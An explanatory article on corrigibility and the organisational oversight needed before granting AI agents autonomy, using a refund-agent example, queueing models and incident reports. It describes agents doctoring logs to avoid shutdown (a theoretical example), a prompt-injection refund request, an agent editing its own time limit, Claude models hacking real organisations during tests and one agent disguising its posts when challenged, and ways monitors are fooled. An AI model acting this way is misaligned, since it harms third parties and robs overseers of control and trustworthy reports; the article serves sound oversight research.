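# Organisational oversight and corrigibility: the governance capacity needed before giving AI agents autonomy

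## What corrigibility is and why it depends on the organisation

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction, modification or shutdown by the people entitled to order it, without resisting or evading. AI safety researchers took up the idea in the 2010s, with hypothetical machines more capable than their makers in mind. It is now a practical matter because companies use AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions, and some of those actions are wrong. Whether anyone corrects a wrong action depends partly on the system and partly on the organisation: who is watching, how much time they have, what they are authorised to do, and whether the off switch works.

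### An agent that issues refunds

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model plans a step, carries it out through a software tool, observes the result and plans the next one. In OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, an agent consists of a model, tools and written instructions, and the loop runs until it meets an exit condition such as a final answer, an error or a maximum number of turns. A simple chatbot doesn't count, because its model does not control a workflow.

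Customer refunds are one of OpenAI's examples. Suppose an online retailer sets up an agent to handle complaints, and a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, checks the returns policy, concludes that the customer qualifies and uses the payment tool to refund $40 to the customer's card. No employee has seen any of this. The retailer's only limit is that the agent must pass refunds over $50 to a person.

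That limit is part of the agent's autonomy, meaning the range of actions it may take without a person approving each one. If the retailer raises the limit to $500 or lets the agent cancel orders, the agent has more autonomy even though the model is the same. Some frameworks rank such permissions as levels of autonomy. OpenAI advises sending large refunds, cancellations and payments to a human until confidence in the agent's reliability grows.

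The retailer is the deployer, which Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines as a body "using an AI system under its authority". The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An AI laboratory that runs its own model on its own code is both. In the retailer's case, a separate company trained the model, including whatever disposition it has to accept correction, and the retailer decides who monitors the refunds.

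Agents act with less human oversight than chatbots, and Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* notes that this leaves more room for them to misread what a user intends. They can also go wrong while following their rules exactly. In The Next Web's *Why businesses need clearer limits before AI agents are authorized to act*, Chandoor, a practitioner with two decades of experience in financial services, describes a customer who wants $500 from an agent with a $50 limit and asks for ten $50 refunds. Each refund looks permissible on its own, so the agent could pay all ten.

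### Why an agent might resist correction

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". They reasoned that programmers are unlikely to get a complicated goal exactly right the first time, and so will need to change it later. Their definition has four conditions. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least tell the programmers. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new agents, and those agents must be corrigible too.

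Operators can stop ordinary software and edit it, but Soares and colleagues expected that a sufficiently capable goal-seeking agent would have a reason to prevent this. They considered an agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. For almost any such rule, the agent's expected score is higher if it keeps running and keeps its present goal. The agent evaluates a change of goal by its present goal, so the change counts as a loss even if the agent knows that its programmers had always meant to give it the other goal. On this argument, a refund agent built to maximise the number of complaints it closes would have a reason to prevent its manager from making it count only the complaints it closes correctly.

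They analysed this problem using a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. It is scored on its ordinary goal if nobody presses the button and on a separate shutdown goal if somebody does. In an invented example, the refund agent expects 100 points if it carries on and 10 if it shuts down, and there is a 50% chance that its manager will press the button after reading the unaltered logs. The agent's expected score is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55. It could also doctor the logs, which takes effort worth 5 points off its ordinary score but cuts the chance of a press to 10%. Its expected score would then be 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 10 = 86.5, so a score-maximising agent doctors the logs.

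Giving the agent more points for shutting down than for carrying on creates the opposite problem. At 200 points for shutdown, normal behaviour yields 150, while frightening the manager into pressing the button (again at a loss of 5 points, and with a nine in ten chance of success) yields 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 200 = 189.5. In this example, neither trick raises the agent's score if shutting down and carrying on are worth the same. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of both failures and looked for ways to keep an agent indifferent to its button, but had no design that met all their requirements. They also doubted that a penalty for deception would solve the problem, because an agent with a reason to mislead people would look for ways to do so that the penalty's definition did not cover.

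Theorists disagree about how far this argument applies. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that although staying switched on may serve many individual goals, an agent can have several goals at once, and respect for what people want may outweigh the others. Thorstad also separates what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers once somebody has asked it to stop. A dog would rather eat what it has found, but still drops it when told. A request to stop also gives the agent information, since people rarely ask unless they have seen something wrong. Thorstad disputes only the claim that it is hard to build competent agents that would shut down when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, and grants that some current models resist shutdown in some situations. Still, the objection seems to show that having a goal is not enough to make an agent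 resist. Much depends on what else its training has taught it to value. Other theorists have tried to state when a rational agent would allow its own shutdown, notably in the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which *The Oversight Game* (2025) places among the foundations of this field.

### An agent that helps people correct it

Christiano (2017), in a post also titled *Corrigibility*, used the word much more broadly. He wanted an AI system to help its users work out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and keep effective control of their resources. An agent of this kind turns off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer prefers that, so its scores do not have to be delicately balanced.

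Christiano thought the problem was easier than Soares and colleagues did. In his view, an agent needs only a rough model of human preferences to predict that people want the off button to work and don't want to be lied to. An agent that slightly misunderstood those preferences would still know that people want it to understand them correctly, and would help them fix the error. He therefore pictured corrigibility as a broad basin that many imperfect designs would slide into, whereas Soares and colleagues saw incentives that a designer would have to remove with great care. But he conceded that an agent can learn corrigible reasoning and still fail to apply it reliably, so learned corrigibility does not adequately protect against an unreliable model.

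Corrigibility in the broader sense would help the retailer considerably. An agent that met only the 2015 conditions would pay the ten refunds, hide nothing, and switch off if the manager told it to. Christiano's agent would tell the manager that the customer has received ten refunds of exactly $50, the most it may pay without asking, and that the rule may need changing. But the message has to reach someone who reads it, has time to think about it, and can change the rule.

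### The correction chain

Suppose, then, that the agent is as corrigible as anyone could wish and obeys every legitimate order at once. Before the retailer can put the ten refunds right, all of the following has to happen:

1. A person or an automatic check observes the error. A log that lists payments one by one will show ten ordinary refunds. Somebody has to group them by customer.
2. A person reviews what the check has found, and has the time and knowledge to tell an abuser from a customer who really did buy ten broken lamps. An employee with four hundred flagged cases and one afternoon will probably wave this one through.
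3. The reviewer escalates the case to someone with the authority to act. A support clerk may be quite sure of the abuse and have no right to touch the agent's settings. (*Who Can Change Course?* (2026) calls an institution's ability to turn a well-founded challenge into a decision that changes practice "authoritative corrigibility".)
4. That person stops the agent or undoes its actions. If the only switch shuts down the whole customer service system, the manager may hesitate to use it on a Saturday. If the money has already left the customer's account, switching off the agent will not bring it back.
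5. The agent accepts the correction, and does not carry on paying by some other route.

Only the fifth step concerns the agent's disposition. If any of the other four is missing, the refunds continue, even though the agent has not violated either definition of corrigibility. It would have stopped if anyone with the authority had told it to.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) proposes a rough measure for deployers that have nothing better: coverage × detection × remediation. To take made-up numbers, suppose the retailer's monitoring covers 80% of refunds, its reviewers detect half of the bad ones they could have seen, and it repairs 90% of those. It then corrects 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 36%, of its bad refunds, even if the agent never disobeys. If the agent ignored one order in twenty, the figure would drop to about 34%. With an obedient agent, raising detection from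 50% to 75% would lift it to 54%. An average can mislead here, because an agent that resists one order in twenty might resist the one that matters most. Still, a deployer whose reviewers miss half of what they could catch has more to gain from better oversight than from a more obedient model.

Even the fifth step depends on the organisation, because an agent has to know whose corrections to accept. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals (the parties with a rightful claim to direct it), from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a customer tells the agent to ignore all previous instructions and refund $1,000. A submissive agent would issue the refund, while a corrigible one would refuse the customer and obey the manager, provided that somebody has decided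 that the manager outranks the customer and what happens when the manager and the developer disagree. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) warns that an agent that accepts changes to its goals will also accept changes that serve narrow private interests, so it matters who may make them and through which channels.

The organisation can also build some of the acceptance into its software. If the manager withdraws the agent's permission to use the payment tool, the payment system will block the next refund whatever the model tries. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this power to revoke, narrow or override an agent's permissions as system-level corrigibility. The survey also finds a gap between authorisation specialists, who assume that the agent will abide by properly placed enforcement, and safety researchers, who worry about agents that reason about their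 constraints and comply only when monitored.

### Oversight, control and three ways to supervise

In everyday use, oversight means watching a system's behaviour to judge it and intervene where needed. Manheim and Homewood think that regulators and companies use the word too loosely, and they separate it from control. They define control as operational measures that act before or during the system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight either comes after the event or works at the level of policy and management, and it aims to detect failures, repair them, or give people a reason to avoid the next one. If the retailer has coded the $50 limit into the payment tool, that limit is control, while a monthly audit of refunds is oversight. An automatic alert about repeated refunds to one customer is also oversight, but it prevents a loss only if someone can block the payments, so oversight that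 is meant to prevent harm needs control as well.

The border depends on how one defines the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a human inspector at the end, which a manager can describe as a machine plus a separate overseer or as a single system that includes a person. They ask for a plain statement of which risk each measure addresses and how it could fail. By that test, the $50 limit does badly against the ten refunds, because it works on each payment but nobody wrote a rule about sequences of payments.

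One of the three main ways people can take part in supervision is to approve each of the agent's actions in advance, such as each refund it issues. This is usually called "human in the loop". It gives the most control over individual actions, if the employee has the time and information to refuse. Manheim and Homewood warn that organisations often include a person only to meet a formal requirement, in a process designed with no room for that person's judgement.

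Or the employee can let the agent run, watch what it does and step in when something looks wrong ("human on the loop"). The employee then has to notice the problem, understand it and act before the harm is done. Some systems, such as the fuel injection in a car, move too fast for that. Others are slow enough but too hard to understand. Manheim and Homewood doubt that anyone can meaningfully oversee a language model's changes to complex software in real time, since even the software's developers often cannot tell what a change will do.

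The remaining way is to audit afterwards, which suits errors that the organisation can reverse at an acceptable cost. Banks, for instance, catch some fraud after the payment has gone through but soon enough to reverse it. The retailer might rely on audits for $40 refunds but not for an agent that deletes customer accounts. When nobody can reverse an action, an audit can still prevent a repeat, but it doesn't help the first customer affected.

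As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving an agent's individual actions towards letting it work and interrupting it when necessary. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic figures showing that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent proceed without approving individual actions about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, that share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in roughly 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newcomers. Resilient Cyber interprets this as a deliberate change of strategy, which is plausible. But the interruption rate does not measure how many errors passed without an interruption. Someone waiting for the result of a task they gave an agent is also better placed to notice trouble than a retailer whose agent is answering thousands of strangers.

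Manheim and Homewood put the burden of proof on whoever develops or deploys the system. Saying that there is a human in the loop does not show that supervision works, and they argue that for some systems no available method is good enough. The retailer in the example would like to raise the limit from $50 to $500 because its staff spend their days approving refunds that are nearly all fine. How much of the correction chain must exist and work before the retailer raises the limit?

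## Knowing what the agents are doing

A retailer that wants to raise its agent's refund limit first needs to see what the agent does under the current limit. Agent software usually keeps logs, but this step in the correction chain also requires somebody to know which agents exist, connect each action to its cause, and read the resulting record. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that it had held records of serious incidents for months before anyone searched them.

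### What to record

The retailer first needs a list of its agents, because if an agent isn't listed, probably nobody is watching it. The retailer may run one agent for refunds and another for delivery questions, while its web developers use a coding agent and its office software came with a scheduling agent that nobody requested. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, notes that suppliers now build agents into everyday productivity tools, which puts them in the hands of non-technical staff by default.

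Each agent on the list needs an identity, an owner and a set of permissions. Reid and colleagues want the identity to be specific enough to distinguish two running copies of the same agent, and tied to a named person who answers for the agent's configuration and behaviour. They also advise deployers to manage agents in the system that already controls staff permissions. An agent should have its own permissions rather than borrow someone's password. If the refund agent pays through a support clerk's login, the payment will be recorded under the clerk's name. If it shares an account with the delivery agent, nobody can tell which agent paid. Mature standards already provide the technology to prevent this, so a deployer that can't trace an action to an owner has usually not set it up.

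The list can also change while the agents are running. Some agents launch sub-agents to do part of a job, and a sub-agent may carry on after someone terminates the agent that launched it. A spreadsheet updated quarterly will not show these changes, so the software that launches a sub-agent has to register it, with an owner and preferably an expiry time.

Then there is the log itself. Reid and colleagues recommend recording the whole chain of execution: each agent's actions, the messages between agents, the intermediate results and enough context for an investigator to reconstruct what led to a failure. For the $40 lamp refund, a log of this kind might look like this (the details are invented):

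| Time | Who made the entry | What happened | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Website | Customer writes that a lamp arrived broken | Opens case 8841 |
| 10:02:14 | Refund agent, copy 17 | Looks up the order: one lamp, $40, delivered | Case 8841; staff instructions, version 12 |
| 10:02:19 | Refund agent, copy 17 | Concludes that the customer qualifies | Case 8841; returns policy of 3 March |
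| 10:02:21 | Refund agent, copy 17 | Requests a $40 refund | Case 8841; permission to refund up to $50 |
| 10:02:22 | Payment system | Pays $40 to the customer's card | Case 8841; payment 60317 |

The case number links instruction, action and effect, so an auditor can trace a payment back to the customer's message and the version of the staff instructions that the agent was following. If the returns policy of 3 March turns out to be obsolete, the agent's owner can search for every other refund that relied on it. The last entry comes from the payment system because an agent's report of a payment doesn't prove that money moved.

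Many companies would keep only that last line. It is enough for the accounts, but it would not explain why the agent paid.

### Checking agents' work in a biology laboratory

Even when a log is good, there is still the question of what people can do with it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists were testing whether coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, could do ordinary laboratory work in a way that scientists would accept. The laboratory team turned pieces of that work, such as running an analysis or drawing a plot, into repeatable tasks, ran the agents under fixed conditions, and examined the outputs, logs and failures. Passi and Singh sat in on meetings and talked with the lead researcher, whom they call Ryo.

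The evidence consists of a few closely described cases from one laboratory, with no failure rates. But the overseers were experts who had set the tasks themselves and whose job was to find mistakes. Most deployers will have less favourable conditions.

In one task the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory's method is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the group. The agent produced a tidy file, which passed because its numbers fell within the permitted margin. The team discovered only when it went back over the agent's steps that the agent had used one fly to stand in for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so Ryo called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

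An audit can therefore find errors that no check of the output would reveal, provided the auditor examines the procedure. If a refund agent paid every complaint under $50 without opening the returns policy, its totals would look normal in any month when nearly all the complaints were genuine. But auditing is slow and comes after the event. In the laboratory, a wrong average did no harm because the team could discard the run.

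Ryo showed Passi and Singh a plot for monitoring agents during a run. The task was to label whether a fly's leg was planted or swinging at each moment of its walk. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the line tracing one leg tip should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, something went wrong before the labelling started. Ryo could check this at a glance without reading any code. But a smaller error might not show up in the plot. One of the programming languages involved counts from zero and another from one. An agent that doesn't account for this attaches every label to the wrong video frame, yet the code runs without an error message and the curves still look right.

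Passi and Singh conclude that builders should give supervisors a few informative cues instead of a running log of everything. For the retailer, a chart of refunds per customer might help more than a live feed of the agent's tool calls. The laboratory is weaker evidence on whether people can keep up with an agent in real time, because the team did not watch its agents continuously. Passi and Singh think keeping up is exceptionally difficult, because the supervisor has as much information to interpret as an auditor and must do it before the agent moves on.

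Steering means setting limits and giving directions before the work starts. The laboratory team argued about how much to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into what was meant to be a test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt cost more to run.

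A deployer can give an agent detailed directions without worrying about giving the solution away, but somebody must foresee each mistake and write a direction against it. A manager who has to spell out every detail loses much of the benefit of delegating. An agent also may not follow its directions. Passi and Singh recall that when Sakana AI tested an automated researcher in 2024, some experiments ran past their time limit and the system tried to edit the code to extend it. A deployer should therefore keep an agent's limits where the agent cannot edit them, and log changes to those limits as carefully as it logs the agent's ordinary work.

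If an outside company supplies the agent, that company may hold much of the log. Passi and Singh advise deployers to set conditions for adopting the agent, covering access to incident records, retention periods and the right to an independent assessment. They also advise deciding in advance what counts as an incident, and would include cases like that of the single fly, where an unacceptable method produced an acceptable result.

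### When several agents share a task

The auditor's job grows quickly when agents work together. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent plans and four others write code, run it, handle files and browse the web. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words that would take about half an hour to read.

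Logs are hard to interpret partly because they are long. Reid and colleagues explain that the reasoning behind a decision is also spread across the messages between agents and each agent's context, meaning the text it is working from. Every entry in the log may be clear without any single entry explaining the whole decision. In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes an accurate summary to a booking agent, but the summary does not mention the departure airport or the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. An investigator would find a reasonable request, an accurate summary and a valid booking. The booking agent's mistaken assumption would appear in the log only if the system recorded what each agent inferred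 as well as what it received.

Agents can spread a mistake through shared files even when none of them sends a message about it. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work on shared tasks. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a suitable name, and every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them that it did not exist.

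One remedy is for agents to fill in a short record for the human overseer at each handoff, giving the objective, sender, receiver, task and relevant context. If the chatbot had also had to fill in a form with a field for the departure airport, the blank would have prompted a question to the contractor. A tag on each shared file showing who made it, and on what evidence, would have distinguished the empty file from a list that somebody had actually found. Reid and colleagues also recommend an interaction graph, a diagram of how information flows between agents. An investigator with a graph that also showed where files came from could have traced the AI Village's confusion to its source without reading four days of messages.

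A deployer can test whether the record of a finished workflow is intelligible by asking its reviewers to reconstruct what happened and why, what evidence the agents used, and where somebody could have intervened. The deployer then measures how accurate the answers are, how long the reviewers took, which handoffs they missed and how confident they were. A seeded-error test, by contrast, measures whether reviewers catch a known mistake.

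Reid and colleagues offer these measures as options for a deployer to weigh against their cost. They acknowledge that better records cannot always identify a culprit, because harm sometimes comes from a combination of individually reasonable actions. For such cases, they suggest deciding beforehand which person is accountable. From their conversations with companies in mid-2026, they judged that few organisations had deliberately connected agents across business functions. The main exception was coding agents that launch helpers, so software teams are likely to encounter unreadable logs before customer service departments do.

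### The test environments that reached the internet

To test how well their models can hack, AI developers set them exercises on simulated networks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models taking such tests had entered the real systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that ran the test environment, had left the environment connected to the internet. Both companies thought it had no internet access, and the models' prompt included that claim.

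An incident at OpenAI led Anthropic to discover its own three cases. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On 23 July, Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests and began reviewing 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had identified all three cases, the earliest from April. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

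So the transcripts had existed for up to three months, and finding the cases took about a day once somebody looked. Anthropic says the problem could have been exposed sooner by checking every route to the internet before the tests, monitoring the logs live, or reviewing the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. The network log seems the most promising record. If an environment should have no outside connection, a single entry showing one is enough to raise the alarm, and nobody has to interpret what the model was trying to do.

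Reading only a sample of transcripts is a poor way to find rare incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic conceded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. The three cases involved six runs out of 141,006. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Even if the sample had included one, the reviewer would still have had to recognise what the transcript showed.

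Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth case, from January, that the company's July search had missed. Anthropic had delegated that search to AI agents and limited it to runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Staff came across the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. An accurate inventory of test environments, with a verified note of what each could connect to, would have put those runs in the July search. Anthropic instead widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious. People spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed more than 750,000 hours.

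The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed its own incident much sooner. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had not expected them to use it against real people and organisations, as they did in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff were reading the agent's activity within minutes and had terminated every run within an hour.

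Even so, the activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked it earlier. Luck may also have played a part, because the alert came from traffic through an anonymity network. AISI allowed internet access, so an ordinary connection might not have stood out. When somebody publicly challenged one agent's work, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. AISI could compare the posts with its own record of the run, but a deployer whose agents can write to their own logs would not have that protection.

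These models were attempting hacking exercises with some of their usual safeguards switched off, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a refund agent would misbehave. They are better evidence about the organisations, because Anthropic hadn't tested its belief about what its agents could reach, and the retailer probably has several untested beliefs of its own. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify that the environment is isolated before every test and to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during the test. The retailer could do something similar by using the refund agent's account to try the things it thinks the agent can't do.

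### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out a chain of reasoning as they work. Investigators can read it to learn why an agent acted, though it may not reflect what drove the action. Reid and colleagues still count it among the best monitoring tools available, because the model uses the text as working notes and, for some tasks, must write down certain steps to succeed. They warn that training a model against a monitor's verdicts may teach it to hide what the monitor is meant to detect. Passi and Singh are more critical of explanations that an agent gives after the event, which can be coherent but wrong.

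In July, Anthropic attributed the models' behaviour in the incidents largely to a mistaken belief that the real systems were part of the simulation, as the models had written in their reasoning. In September, it said that it should not have made such strong claims from that reasoning alone. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript after editing the evidence it saw. If the mistaken belief had been the main cause of its behaviour, clearer signs that the systems were real should have made it stop. Those signs made it more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Opus 4.7, had written that its target was real but fell within the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, so its stated assumption does seem to have mattered.

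The same weakness affects automatic monitors. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they caught the other cases but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. An auditor at the retailer who reads that "the customer qualifies" should check that claim against the order and the returns policy.

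## How much review an organisation can supply

A clerk needs a few minutes to check one refund properly. This adds little work if the refund agent requests approval a few times a day, but at sixty requests an hour, the clerks' attention limits how much the agent can safely do. The retailer has to know what that limit is.

Software teams are already running into limits on how much they can review. A programmer or a coding agent submits a change as a pull request, which somebody should read before it is merged into the program. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures that the software analytics company Faros AI collected in 2025 from more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, the average request was 154% larger, and review time rose by 91%. These are a vendor's figures, and "review time" may include time a request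 spent waiting. But *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of five coding agents, also concludes that human attention is becoming the scarce resource.

### Review as a queue

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to work that an AI system drafts and people check. The arrival rate is the number of requests per hour, and the mean review time is the attention an average request takes. Capacity is the attention available, so four clerks supply 240 minutes per hour. Utilisation is the attention demanded divided by capacity.

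Suppose the refund agent sends four clerks 60 requests an hour, and each takes 3 minutes on average. They demand 180 minutes of attention per hour, so utilisation is 180/240 = 0.75. The clerks are free for a quarter of their time, but customers still have to wait, because requests arrive at random and some take longer than others. The mean wait before a clerk starts on a request is

mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m/C

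where ρ is utilisation, m is the mean review time and C is capacity (here 4, for four clerks). The term c² is the squared coefficient of variation: the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. It is 0 if every review takes exactly 3 minutes and grows as the reviews become more uneven. With c² = 1, the mean wait is 0.75/0.25 × 1 × 3/4 = 2.25 minutes. The same four clerks do much worse as requests increase:

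| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait if c² = 1 | Mean wait if c² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.75 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| 60 | 0.75 | 2.25 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| 70 | 0.875 | 5.25 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 75 | 0.94 | 11.25 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 78 | 0.975 | 29 minutes | 73 minutes |
| 80 | 1.00 | no stable length | no stable length |

Going from 60 to 75 requests an hour adds a quarter to the work but makes the wait five times as long, because ρ/(1 − ρ) grows from 3 to 15. Variation in review times lengthens the wait further. If 36 of every 37 requests take 2 minutes and the other takes 39, the mean is still 3 minutes, but c² is 4 and the wait at 75 requests an hour is about 28 minutes. A manager who tracked only the average review time would see nothing unusual. At 80 requests an hour, the clerks have no spare time to catch up after a busy spell, so the queue never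 settles at a stable length. At 90, it grows by about 10 requests an hour, which leaves 80 customers waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift.

The formula is a theorem from the 1930s, and Bartolucci and Vivo have no field data, so how well it applies here depends on whether its assumptions hold. It treats the four clerks as one who works four times as fast. The standard formula for four separate clerks gives somewhat shorter waits, about 1.5 minutes at 60 requests an hour and 10.4 at 75, so the simplification matters little near the limit. The model also assumes that requests arrive independently. Agents may ask in bursts, as Waymo's driverless cars did when a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights and a backlog of requests built up. Bursts lengthen the wait much as uneven review times do. Only people qualified to judge a case count towards capacity. If just one of the four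 clerks may approve refunds above $200, those refunds have their own queue, with at most a quarter of the capacity.

### Why busy reviewers check less

So far the clerks have spent as long on each request as it needs, but Bartolucci and Vivo also consider reviewers who choose how long to check each draft. Each hour spent on one draft delays the rest of the queue, which costs θ, and each missed error costs K. Checking removes the remaining risk at a rate κ, so the first few minutes reduce it most. To minimise total cost, a reviewer should skip every draft whose chance of containing an error is below θ/(κK) and check each riskier draft until its remaining risk falls to that level.

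In one of the paper's illustrations, the threshold is 10.6%, and a draft with a 30% chance of error gets about half an hour of checking to bring its risk down to that level. If risky drafts become more common while the number of drafts stays the same, checking and rework take up more of the team's time, and the cost of delay triples. The threshold then rises to 32.9%, so the same draft gets no checking.

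In this model, the reviewer neglects the draft because other cases are waiting, not out of laziness or bias. The threshold is a mathematical result, but its link to congestion is less certain. Bartolucci and Vivo call it plausible that a heavier load raises θ, but not automatic, because the amount of checking and rework changes too. The formula does suggest that managers can influence how seriously reviewers take escaped errors. A reviewer whose manager counts only the cases cleared per hour has little reason to worry about the errors that get through.

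Public software projects show a similar pattern. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Duma and colleagues, who found that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review. It also cites Zhong and colleagues, whose analysis of 278,790 review conversations found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that people review a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of human ones, though the share is rising. Some of the unreviewed changes were probably trivial, and company projects may differ from public ones.

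Clerks clear requests faster when they approve them unread, so the retailer could not detect the problem from the length of the queue. Reid and colleagues call this condition oversight saturation and warn that it can be present long before any failure exposes it. The retailer would learn more by measuring how long its clerks spend on each decision and whether that time falls as the queue grows.

### Whether the agent saves any attention

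The retailer may have bought the agent because its clerks were overloaded. Bartolucci and Vivo prove that an AI system can relieve an overloaded team only if checking its work and repairing the errors that the checks miss together take less attention, on average, than doing the task by hand.

Suppose 50 complaints arrive each hour and a clerk needs 6 minutes to settle one without help. That makes 300 minutes of work each hour for a team that has 240 minutes available. With the agent, a clerk spends 2 minutes checking each proposed refund, but one in ten later turns out to be wrong and takes another 20 minutes to fix. The average is 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 4 minutes, which is less than the 6 minutes needed without the agent. The agent must handle more than 60% of the complaints to bring the load below 240 minutes. If one proposal in four is wrong, the average rises to 7 minutes, and every complaint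 the retailer gives to the agent adds to the overload, however quickly the agent writes its proposal.

An agent can reduce the average time per task and still lengthen the wait. In the paper's illustration, a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With AI it takes 51 minutes on average, with many 30-minute checks and a few very long repairs. If one task arrives every two hours, the mean wait is 33 minutes by hand and 42 with AI. When more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, the wait is shorter with AI, because the team working by hand is close to overload. The result depends on counting all the repairs. For example, if customers take their complaints about wrong refunds to another department, the refund team's figures will look better than they should.

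### Why sending everything to a person can backfire

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, object to having the agent escalate every action as a precaution against these risks, because each escalated case delays all the cases behind it. In the retailer's queue, one more request an hour adds 3 minutes of work. It also adds waiting, summed over all the customers, of about 12 minutes when the queue goes from 60 to 61 requests an hour and nearly four hours when it goes from 75 to 76.

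Wang and Rachev call this added cost the shadow price of capacity. In their model, software scores each task for risk, then either completes it or sends it to a person. They prove that the cheapest policy escalates a task only when the expected cost of an automatic mistake is at least the reviewer's fee plus the shadow price. The threshold for escalation therefore rises or stays the same as the backlog grows. A second theorem shows that the policy should escalate more when the software becomes less reliable, for example because customers have found a new way to deceive it, provided that the added risk outweighs the added crowding.

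They also simulated a content-moderation team of five reviewers, with more posts arriving than the team could check. A policy that adjusted to both the backlog and the software's reliability had a modelled cost 55% lower than one with a fixed threshold. Nearly all of that reduction came from adjusting to the backlog, since a policy that ignored reliability did almost as well. The fixed policy may have been a weak comparison, because it left the reviewers with an average of only 0.22 posts. The paper gives the team's capacity as 7.5 posts a minute, although five reviewers checking 1.2 each would handle only 6.

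A rule that reviews less when people are busy needs a limit, or it could let any action through at busy times. Wang and Rachev set a level of risk above which a person must always decide. They prove that if these compulsory cases exceed the team's capacity on average, no policy can respect the limit and also keep the queue finite. The only remedies are more reviewers or less work. Suppose the retailer has 40 compulsory cases an hour in normal times and 100 during bad spells, which make up a fifth of the time. The average is 52 an hour, well below the 80 the clerks can review. But the queue still grows by 20 cases an hour during a bad spell, so a spell that lasted a day would leave 480 cases waiting.

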